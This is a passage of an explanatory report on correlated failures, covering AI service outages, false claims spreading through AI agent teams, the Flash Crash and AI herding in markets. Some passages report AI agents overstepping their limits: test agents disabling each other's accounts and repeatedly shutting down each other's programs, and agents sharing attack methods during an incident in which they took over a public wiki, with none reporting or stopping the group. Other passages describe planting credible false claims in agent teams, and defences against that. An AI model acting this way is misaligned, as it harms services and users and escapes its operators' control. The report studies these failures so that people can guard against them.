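| SpaceXAI (Grok) | 13:30 to about 17:00 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | 14:43 to 15:17, with further errors until 16:55 | A routing error, for the trouble that began at 14:43 |

Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident. No common cause has been established for the three confirmed outages. According to CircleID, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare, which many online services depend on, reported no major incidents at the time.

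The most plausible link is between Claude and Grok, because Anthropic rents computing from SpaceXAI, which apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, shows that engineers identified the cause within 15 minutes of the first notice, but it does not specify the cause.

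The rental agreement doesn't establish that a shared fault was to blame. Anthropic had taken all the capacity of one data centre, Colossus 1, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Constantin (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that the rent is $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic had all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably ran somewhere else, so a single fault would have had to reach more than one data centre, perhaps through a shared network or power supply. Anthropic also uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft infrastructure, and the trouble could have started there. The seven-minute gap between the start times doesn't settle the question either, because it may only reflect how soon each company noticed.

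ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour later. ITPro mentions speculation that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. That would have been a cascade rather than a common-cause failure, but extra traffic doesn't obviously cause a routing error, and OpenAI did not report a surge.

Coincidence is hard to rule out. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once, but how unusual depends on what counts as an outage. If each service has r outages a month, each lasting a fraction d of a month, all three overlap by chance about 3r³d² times a month. For three-hour outages, that is about once every 200 years if each service has two a month, and about once every year and a half if each has ten. Outages also tend to cluster at busy times and when engineers are making changes. If they all fell within the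 same quarter of the week, overlaps would be 16 times as common.

OpenAI (2026) reports that a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted traffic in one region on 23 July 2026, causing errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic then caused a second wave of disruption. A customer who used Codex as a backup for ChatGPT would have had little protection that day.

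Using separate companies should help more, though Ticong (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching helps little when several fail together. To estimate β for a pair of AI providers, a customer would need to know which data centres and networks the two share, and providers don't routinely publish this.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

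The obvious remedy for shared faults is to make systems deliberately different. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped that if separate teams wrote programs from the same specification, the programs would fail independently and a majority vote among them would be extremely reliable.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random inputs.

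The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed about 700 times in a million tests. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, when only about 126 such cases would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. Some of the students had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

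Readers often take this experiment as proof that variety doesn't work, but the same data show a large benefit:

| Arrangement | Average failures per million inputs | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 702 |
| Both of two versions fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| At least two of three versions fail | 37 | 1.1 |

A majority vote among three versions failed about 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, it would have failed more than 600 times less often. In the beta-factor model, β for an average pair of versions was about 2%, far better than the value near 100% for two copies of one program.

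Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained why separate teams are not enough. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, which is higher for difficult inputs. The chance that two independently written versions both fail is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus its variance. Any variation in difficulty therefore raises the rate of joint failure, even if the teams never communicate. The same effect produced the 13% in the example with easy and hard questions.

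The programs were small and written by students, so the 2% is not a reliable estimate for other software. Supporters of the method also argued that stricter development rules would have removed some of the shared mistakes.

### Combining AI models

Variety is cheaper with AI models, since a customer can send the same question to models from several companies. If three models are each wrong on 10% of questions, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong on at most 2.8%. If half of each model's errors fall on questions that all three get wrong in the same way, and the rest are independent, the vote can be wrong on up to 5.8%. The vote still removes almost half of a single model's errors, at three times the cost.

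Mixing models can also lower quality by bringing in weaker ones. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, had several open models draft answers and improve on one another's drafts. The mixture scored 65.1%, against 57.5% for GPT-4o, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a system's answers to a reference model's. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, combined repeated answers from only the best model in the group. This beat the mixture by 6.6% on the same test and by an average of 3.8% across several others.

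These experiments measured the average quality of answers when all the models were working. They didn't test a bad update or an outage at one supplier, which is when a second supplier is most useful. A power company might reasonably use the best single model every day and still keep a contract with another developer. The company would have to test the second model on its own hard cases, because Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a different brand name is weak evidence of different errors.

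### The case for standardising

Using several products makes more work even when they are equally good, because staff have to learn, configure and patch each one. A widely used product also has more people looking for its faults, and its supplier can afford more testing, so a small supplier may have more failures than a large one.

Suppose all 100 clinics in a region use one records system, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops them all. If they instead use five equally reliable systems, each serving 20 clinics, the average loss is still one clinic stopped per year. But the region now has about a 5% chance of losing 20 clinics and almost no chance of losing all 100. If the smaller suppliers' systems each have a 2% chance of a fault, the average loss doubles.

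The better arrangement depends on how fast the harm grows with the number of clinics closed. If it grows in proportion, five systems are worth having only if they are at least as reliable as the single one. If it grows as the 1.5th power, as Carreras and colleagues assumed for blackouts, five systems do less harm as long as their fault rate stays below about 2.2%. The faster the harm grows, the less reliable the systems a planner should accept for the sake of variety. There is a good case that harm grows faster than in proportion here, because neighbouring clinics can take in patients from 20 closed ones but not from 100.

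Two different systems are safer than one if either can do the job alone. But if both hold the same patient records, a thief needs to break into only one, and has more flaws to try because the systems differ. An organisation that used three programming languages on its public websites might have had fewer PHP servers to patch in October 2026, but it would also have had to watch for flaws in two other languages.

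In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) proposed a compromise in which every machine runs the same software but automatically varies details such as where the program sits in memory. An attack that relies on a fixed layout then fails on most machines, while staff still have only one product to maintain. Such variation doesn't help against an error in the program's logic, such as CrowdStrike's missing field, and it would not make copies of an AI model reason differently.

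Operators can also standardise most of a system and make only the backup different. NASA's Space Shuttle had four computers running identical flight software and a fifth running a program that a separate company had written. The backup never had to take over in flight, but it did delay the first launch by two days in April 1981. Garman (1981) explains in *The "BUG" Heard 'Round the World* that a rare timing error at start-up left the four main computers out of step with the fifth, so the backup could not monitor them properly.

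## Errors passed from one AI agent to another

Several AI models can be wrong at once because they share a flaw. One model's mistake can also spread to models that would not have made it themselves. This happens in teams of AI agents, where each agent does part of a job and sends its results to other agents, which may treat those results as facts.

### A valve that nobody opened

Suppose the invented town's water utility uses four AI agents to plan maintenance. A crew's handwritten log contains the entry "Valve 12, reopen Tuesday", a reminder to do the job. The records agent misreads it as a report and writes that the crew reopened valve 12 on Tuesday. The reporting agent puts "valve 12: open" in the daily summary. The planning agent writes that records confirm valve 12 is open, so the eastern main can supply the whole district. The control agent closes the western main for repairs, and the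 district loses its water because valve 12 is still closed.

Only the records agent misread anything, when it guessed what an unclear note meant. The other three agents responded sensibly to the information they received, but the guess was being treated as a confirmed fact by the time it reached the control agent.

An overloaded service usually shows symptoms such as queues, late answers and error messages. Here every agent answered promptly and in the right format, so a monitor looking for those symptoms would have found nothing wrong. Spare capacity would not have helped, and running the control agent again would probably have produced the same decision. To catch the error, someone had to compare the claim with the valve itself, or at least with the original log.

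### What a check is worth

If each step in a chain is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and any error spoils the result, then a chain of n steps is correct with probability pⁿ. At p = 95%, a chain of 10 steps is correct 60% of the time, and a chain of 20 steps only 36%.

A checker could examine every step and have the errors it catches corrected. If it catches 80% of every kind of error, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%. If it can't recognise half of the errors, perhaps because it is a copy of the agent it is checking, and catches 80% of the other half, 3% of steps are still wrong.

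| Checks at each of 20 steps | Errors left per step | Chance that the whole chain is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| One independent check | 1% | 82% |
| Two independent checks | 0.2% | 96% |
| One check that misses half of all errors | 3% | 54% |
| Two checks that miss the same half | 2.6% | 59% |

With the shared blind spot, even an unlimited number of checks would leave 2.5% of steps wrong, and the chain would be correct only 60% of the time. A position sensor on the valve would therefore probably help more than several extra agents reading the same summary.

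The formula assumes that every error in the chain persists. In practice, a later agent might reject one, and several research groups have measured how often that happens.

### Planted errors

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a false claim through agent teams built with six popular software frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice in the first agent's instructions and recorded which agents later relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end, even though some teams included agents assigned to review the work.

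How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a central manager passes work to the other agents, a false claim that started with the manager had an infection rate of 100%. When it started with a worker, the rate was 10% in one framework and 16% in the other, because the claim could reach the rest of the team only if the manager accepted it.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model similar to those for epidemics. In each round, every colleague who repeats the claim has a probability β of convincing an agent that doesn't yet hold it. If k colleagues repeat it, the agent adopts it with probability

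1 − (1 − β)^k

In teams where all the agents talk to one another, the best fit for β, the probability that one colleague convinces an agent of the claim, was 0.37. At that rate, four colleagues would convince it 84% of the time. All four may have got the claim from the same source, in which case their agreement adds no evidence. Agents that adopted the claim rarely dropped it. The fitted probability that they would, δ, was at most 0.025 per round in any arrangement.

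In the model, a claim held by few agents will spread if βρ(A) is greater than δ. Here A is a table of which agents receive whose messages, and ρ(A) is its largest eigenvalue, which plays a similar role to the eigenvalue in the branching model. If five agents all receive one another's messages, ρ(A) = 4 and βρ(A) is about 1.5, far above the δ of 0.025. The test doesn't work for a strictly one-way chain like the water utility's, where ρ(A) is zero but a false claim can still travel from the first agent to the last.

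When Xie and colleagues inserted false claims into six frameworks as ordinary messages, the claims rarely affected the final result, except in one framework, where they did so in 47% of runs on mathematical problems. When they made the claims look credible, the error reached the final result in at least 77% of runs in five frameworks and in between 32% and 52% in the sixth. An agent's trust in the source seems to matter more than the content of the claim. That is worrying for infrastructure, where agents would have good reason to trust official logs and manuals, including outdated ones.

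### Tracing each claim to its source

Xie and colleagues built a defence that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with a record of earlier claims, which lists each one's source and whether it has been confirmed. The defence lets through claims that follow from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence, to be rewritten. If a claim is neither confirmed nor contradicted, it either passes the claim on with a warning label or checks it separately against outside evidence.

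The fast version of the defence only labels uncertain claims, the balanced version checks uncertain claims from influential agents, and the strict version checks all uncertain claims. The table compares these versions with a method in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines how much the model costs to run.

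| Defence | Final result free of the error | Final result free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The checks did little unless they could block or return a message. When the researchers removed that power, only 3% of final results were free of the error, compared with 2% with no defence at all. Two existing defences blocked too much. They kept the error out of more than three-quarters of final results, but fewer than one run in six gave a usable result.

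Some results were weaker than these averages. In one framework, the fast version kept out only 58% of errors that the researchers had made to look credible. The defence also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the experiment. At the water utility, the defence could have traced "valve 12: open" to an ambiguous log entry and labelled it unconfirmed, but the utility would still have needed a sensor or an inspector to find out whether the valve was open.

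### When later agents correct earlier ones

Passing work along a chain can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models made naturally. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported or false content fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last.

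Of the claims tracked from one agent to the next, 55% were corrected or became less wrong, 21% stayed the same, and 7% got worse. Most of the rest disappeared, and some of the lost material was true. Factual accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.77 along the three-agent chains, while a single model that could look up documents scored 0.82.

Part of the apparent improvement comes from the choice of models. The averages for each model match those for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always answered first in the main experiment and Llama 3 always third. Llama may make fewer unsupported claims regardless of position. In a further test with the models in different orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and 0.33 when it went last, so seeing earlier answers probably did help, but by less than it appeared to in the main experiment.

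The two studies may differ because agents can check some claims against their training but not others. A model trained on many texts about photosynthesis can recognise a mistake in another agent's answer, but it can't use that training to check whether a notice about a particular project is out of date, or whether valve 12 is open. Much of the information that infrastructure agents exchange would be local in this way, so the more pessimistic study is probably the better guide.

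Agents can also fail to pass on true information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and only individual agents knew the decisive facts. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. Making agents more sceptical of one another would limit the spread of false claims, but it could make this problem worse.

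### Predicting the spread from single agents

Testing every possible arrangement of agents would take a lot of computation. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to use measurements of individual agents to predict how a whole team would respond to an error. Their model, REPA, compares two runs of the same task, one with an added error. For each agent, it estimates how much the error changes the agent's input and how much that change affects its output. It then combines these estimates along every path that messages take. In the simplest case, if one agent passes on 80% of an error and the next passes on 50%, the pair passes on 40%. The full model uses matrices instead of single percentages, because one kind of error can turn into another.

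On a set of questions that require facts from several documents, REPA's ranking of how strongly different set-ups would respond to an initial error had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Direct regression, which predicts the final effect from the initial error and ignores the steps between, reached 0.47. On ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark with ten sets of questions, REPA's correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. REPA was only slightly better than direct regression at predicting the size of an effect, with an average error of 0.23 against 0.25. A designer could use it to choose between two team structures, but not to state how often either would fail.

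The same experiments compared an error in one agent's input with the same error in the input that all the agents shared. The single-agent error reduced the accuracy of the final answer by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, and the shared one by 16 to 27 points. In these teams, a common cause did far more damage than an error that had to spread from one agent to the others. A team can outvote or ignore one misinformed member only if the other members have better information.

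Team structure also affects how much agents amplify errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. By the study's measure, teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. The separate agents exchanged no messages, so the higher figure reflects mistakes that went into the combined answer unchecked, not mistakes that agents picked up from one another.

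The benefit of central coordination depends on the task. It improved performance by 81% on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task where each step depended on the last. The errors that Xie and colleagues planted also spread most easily from a coordinator. The evidence therefore favours a coordinator that checks claims against something outside the team over one that only passes them on.

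### Problems that every agent leaves to another

A team of AI agents can do harm even if none of them makes a false statement. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers). All the agents ran the same Claude model. The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

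With the three most capable models, the teams' programs caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with two weaker models. The order changed on a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Operators therefore can't assume that a model will work safely in a team because it does so alone, or because it did so in a team on a different task.

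Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. On the news recommender, this explanation held consistently for only one model.

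Many obvious remedies were unreliable, such as having agents review each other's work, asking reviewers to look for safety problems, opening a group chat, and telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Together, these measures brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, but with Opus 4.6 they closed only part of the gap on the news recommender.

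When eight programmers each check one module, nobody checks the whole program unless a safety lead does. The water utility's agents had the same weakness, since none of them was responsible for checking whether the district would still have water.

All the teams in this study ran Claude models, and another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. The impossible targets also forced a trade-off that many real jobs don't involve.

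### Separate agents, one shared resource

Agents may also work for different people who need the same thing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent. Depending on the setting, the users shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's appointment calendar, or a group order or booking. The table gives the results for two Claude models in the first three settings, as a share of the best possible outcome, for teams whose agents could message each other.

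| Shared resource | Opus 5: one agent for everyone | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Agents in larger teams were often passive. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every team size.

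At the clinic, the Opus 5 teams often failed to book urgent patients in time even though an agent had the relevant information. Paliskara and colleagues examined these failures in scenarios where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, and found that in 80% of them, some agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end. Clearer instructions, including a rule that urgent patients must get a same-day appointment, raised the success rate to 95%, above that of the single agent.

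In group orders, one user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish, often reached the agent placing the order too late. The message was sent to that agent in at least 94% of completed team orders, but it entered the agent's working context before the order was placed only 47% to 67% of the time. The researchers reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout while messages were unread. This fixed 73% of the Opus 5 failures, compared with 46% when they reran the task without the rule.

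Agents that reason alike can also interfere with each other. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. With a model called Sol, giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6.0 jobs to 7.3, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. The different numbers helped agents with otherwise identical information make different choices. They had no effect on the model Haiku, which chose the same option every time.

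In an extreme case, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, and the agents flooded it with programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to only 117 accepted jobs. The overload began when many agents made the same reasonable-looking choice.

### From experiments to live systems

Experiments with planted errors measure how far an error spreads once it exists, but not how often one appears. Suppose a utility's agents handle 1,000 tasks a day, and one task in 1,000 starts with a false claim. If 10% of those claims reach the final decision, the agents make a bad decision about every ten days. At 90%, they make nearly one a day. Xie and colleagues found rates across that whole range, depending on how credible the claim looked. Their tracing software can analyze old message logs, so operators could use it to measure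 how errors that weren't planted spread in systems they already run.

Benchmark tasks also differ from real work in how quickly mistakes are discovered. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that software is unusual because automated tests can expose errors quickly. Long-term planning has no correct answer to check a plan against, and early errors compound. Infrastructure involves both kinds of work. A sensor reading can expose a false claim about a valve within seconds, but a mistaken demand forecast could shape years of decisions before anyone notices.

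The remedies may also be harder to apply outside the laboratory. An organisation that controls every agent can appoint a safety lead, but Reid and colleagues note that no single organisation has that power when agents from several companies interact.

Agents have already caused harm outside experiments. Paliskara and colleagues cite two cases from 2026 in which groups of agents working on a security task did serious damage: an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI agents' takeover of a public wiki in Germany. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review by the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes OpenAI agents using attack methods that other agents had posted on a message board. The Foundation found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. This may reflect diffusion of responsibility, or the agents may simply have seen nothing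 wrong. Because the agents shared methods that worked rather than false claims, the case is evidence that agents can make each other more dangerous, but not that errors cascade between them.

Anthropic based another test on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs. Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, but in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all. The damage stayed inside the test's virtual machines, but the same conflict on a live service could have affected users.

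## Cascades through markets, public agencies and users

The agents that passed on false claims were mostly responding sensibly to what they had received. People and organisations can spread a failure the same way. A trader who sells because prices are falling pushes them down further, and an official who trusts a computer's faulty calculation can pass the error on to thousands of households.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

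On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the Flash Crash. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it together. Their final report, dated 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*), starts with an investment firm that decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

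The firm left the sale to a computer program that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands each minute, the program would sell 900 a minute and finish in 83 minutes. At 40,000 a minute, it would finish in 21 minutes. An earlier sale of this size had taken the firm more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

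The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then began to sell them. The regulators' report gives this sequence:

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders cut their holdings by about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls about 3% |
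| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts, many with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| By about 3:00 | Most shares are trading near their earlier prices again |

The rapid reselling raised trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. The program sold faster as volume rose, creating a feedback loop like the one in which retries keep a server overloaded. Just before the pause, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts, according to Duffy's (2010) testimony for CME Group, which owns the exchange.

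The fall then spread to individual shares. According to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), traders who profit from price differences between markets carried the disruption to other exchanges within minutes. Many firms' automated systems stopped trading because of the unusual price moves, and their buy orders disappeared. Exchanges then matched some sell orders with placeholder bids of a penny. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled those trades.

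CME Group (2010) objected that the firm's sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while it was under way. Both percentages compare the sale with total trading, much of which was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. By the time of the pause, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, roughly ten times as many as the high-frequency traders had held at their peak. Worries about European debt had already made buyers scarce that day, so the sale was the trigger but not the only cause. The selling program followed a fixed rule and did not use machine learning.

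### Trading halts

The five-second pause seems to have worked because it gave buyers time to return while the selling program waited. After the crash, American regulators added pauses for individual shares to the existing market-wide halts. Under current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 before late afternoon stops share trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it again.

Critics argue that a trading halt can speed up the selling it is meant to stop. Suppose trading halts at a 5% fall and the market is down 4.5%. An investor who needs cash today might otherwise have waited for a better price, but now has to sell before a halt makes selling impossible. If enough investors reason this way, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing showed in a 2024 paper that it can arise among fully rational investors.

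China's experience fits the theory. In January 2016 the country introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached the first limit soon after opening, reached the second within minutes of resuming, and closed after less than half an hour. Regulators dropped the system after four trading days. The small gap between the limits probably made matters worse, because investors returning from the first halt had little time before the second.

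In the United States, by contrast, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days in March 2020 as the pandemic spread, triggering a halt each time, but never went on to the 13% limit. An industry working group that reviewed those days concluded that the halts had calmed the market as intended. Neither case shows what would have happened without a halt, and the two are hard to compare because China's market had many more individual investors. On this evidence, halts can help if the limits are far enough apart, but they don't remove the reason for selling.

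### How AI could change a financial crisis

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Danielsson and Uthemann use game theory to argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. Their argument relies on strategic complementarity, meaning that one investor's decision to sell gives others more reason to sell.

In a simplified example, an investor gains 1% by holding on through a false alarm and loses 9% by holding on through a real collapse. If p is the chance of a collapse, selling is better when 9p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 10%. Investors who know that others follow the same rule will sell as soon as they expect others to think the chance is above 10%. In this situation, a program that predicts other investors' sales more accurately sells earlier and does not calm the market. In calmer conditions, the same skill would help the program recognise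 a false alarm, so AI could make small disturbances rarer and large ones faster.

Danielsson and Uthemann add that many AI systems learn from shared data and may therefore reach the same conclusion at the same time. They also doubt that trading halts would contain AI. A pause helps most when it brings in buyers with a different view, but traders who use similar models may all return with the same view.

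Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue that AI acts through weaknesses that markets already have, such as heavy borrowing, so they do not consider it a fundamental threat in itself. One of their concerns is "wrong-way risk". Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that good performance in normal times builds trust in AI, although AI has little information about rare, extreme events. An institution would then rely on AI most when the AI had the least relevant information.

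Regulators have similar concerns. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in 2024 that wide use of similar AI could make markets move together. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes how firms using advanced trading models could take similar positions and then act alike under stress. Barr (2025), then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in his speech *Artificial Intelligence* that AI agents told to maximise profit could converge on manipulating the market together.

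These are warnings about the future. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core trading, investment or lending decisions. Firms often considered it too unpredictable for such work. The committee expected the risk to increase, perhaps rapidly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. The following month, the Bank told lawmakers it was running simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

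### A herding experiment with AI traders

Herding means following other people's trades instead of one's own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the Federal Reserve tested whether language models herd more than people. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 financial professionals traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could see the price and the earlier trades.

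In the main version, both people and models followed their own signal more often than they copied, but the models did so far more. The final column gives results for models that received extra guidance on how to make the most profitable decision:

| Decision | Professionals | AI models | AI models with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the private signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed it for one colour of signal and otherwise didn't trade | 20% | 3% | 22% |
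| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 59% |
| Didn't trade whatever the signal | 17% | 0% | 0% |

Part of AI's apparent calming effect on markets in the first two columns comes from a mistake by the models. In this version, the price moved more slowly than the evidence in the trading history, so copying earlier trades could be profitable. In one round, the history contained four purchases, one sale and one decision not to trade, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal would make the asset worth 30, which ignored the purchases. Four good signals against two bad ones (the sale and the trader's own) give odds of (7/3)² to 1 that the asset is worth 100, or a chance of about 84%. Hansen and Lee, who allowed for some uninformed traders, put the value at 83, so the asset was worth buying at 62 even with a bad signal.

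With guidance, the models used the trading history and often herded. Hansen and Lee (2026) classified 47% of these models' decisions as profitable herding and none as unprofitable herding. A bank would presumably train a trading model to be profitable, so the guided models may better predict real trading. Profitable herding can bring prices closer to an asset's value, but it can also concentrate many sales in a short period.

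The models were also less consistent than the averages suggest. Renaming the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad news cut the share of decisions following the signal from 99% to 51%. The test used Claude 3.5 and 3.7, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro, all much older than today's leading models.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, contrasts this result with a study in which models copied analysts' ratings included in their instructions. It finds no test of which behaviour dominates in live markets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether agents rely more on the crowd when a market is under stress.

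### Traders who agree without copying

AI traders can also make similar trades without seeing one another's decisions. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and value, and measured how similar the remaining parts were. They were more similar between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

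This agreement limits what a trading firm can gain by averaging many models, as it did for copies of one forecasting model. Ross and colleagues estimated that the unexplained part of a single model's trading had a variance of 0.021, and that averaging an unlimited number of models would still leave 0.010, almost half the original variance.

They then simulated a market in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Replacing random traders with AI traders kept the price closer to the true value, because the AI traders bought when the asset was underpriced and sold when it was overpriced. In another test, every AI trader received eight comments in each round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 42%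 of orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

This is good evidence that a false shared source can turn a stabilising group of traders into a harmful one. It is weaker evidence that AI would do worse than people, because no human traders received the same comments. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, which is more forceful than most financial news. Each simulated market used a single AI model, and only three models were tested, so the evidence linking capability to risk comes mainly from the 64 scenarios.

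### Robodebt: one rule, hundreds of thousands of debts

A public agency can spread an error much more directly than a market because its decisions bind the people who receive them. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to find people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

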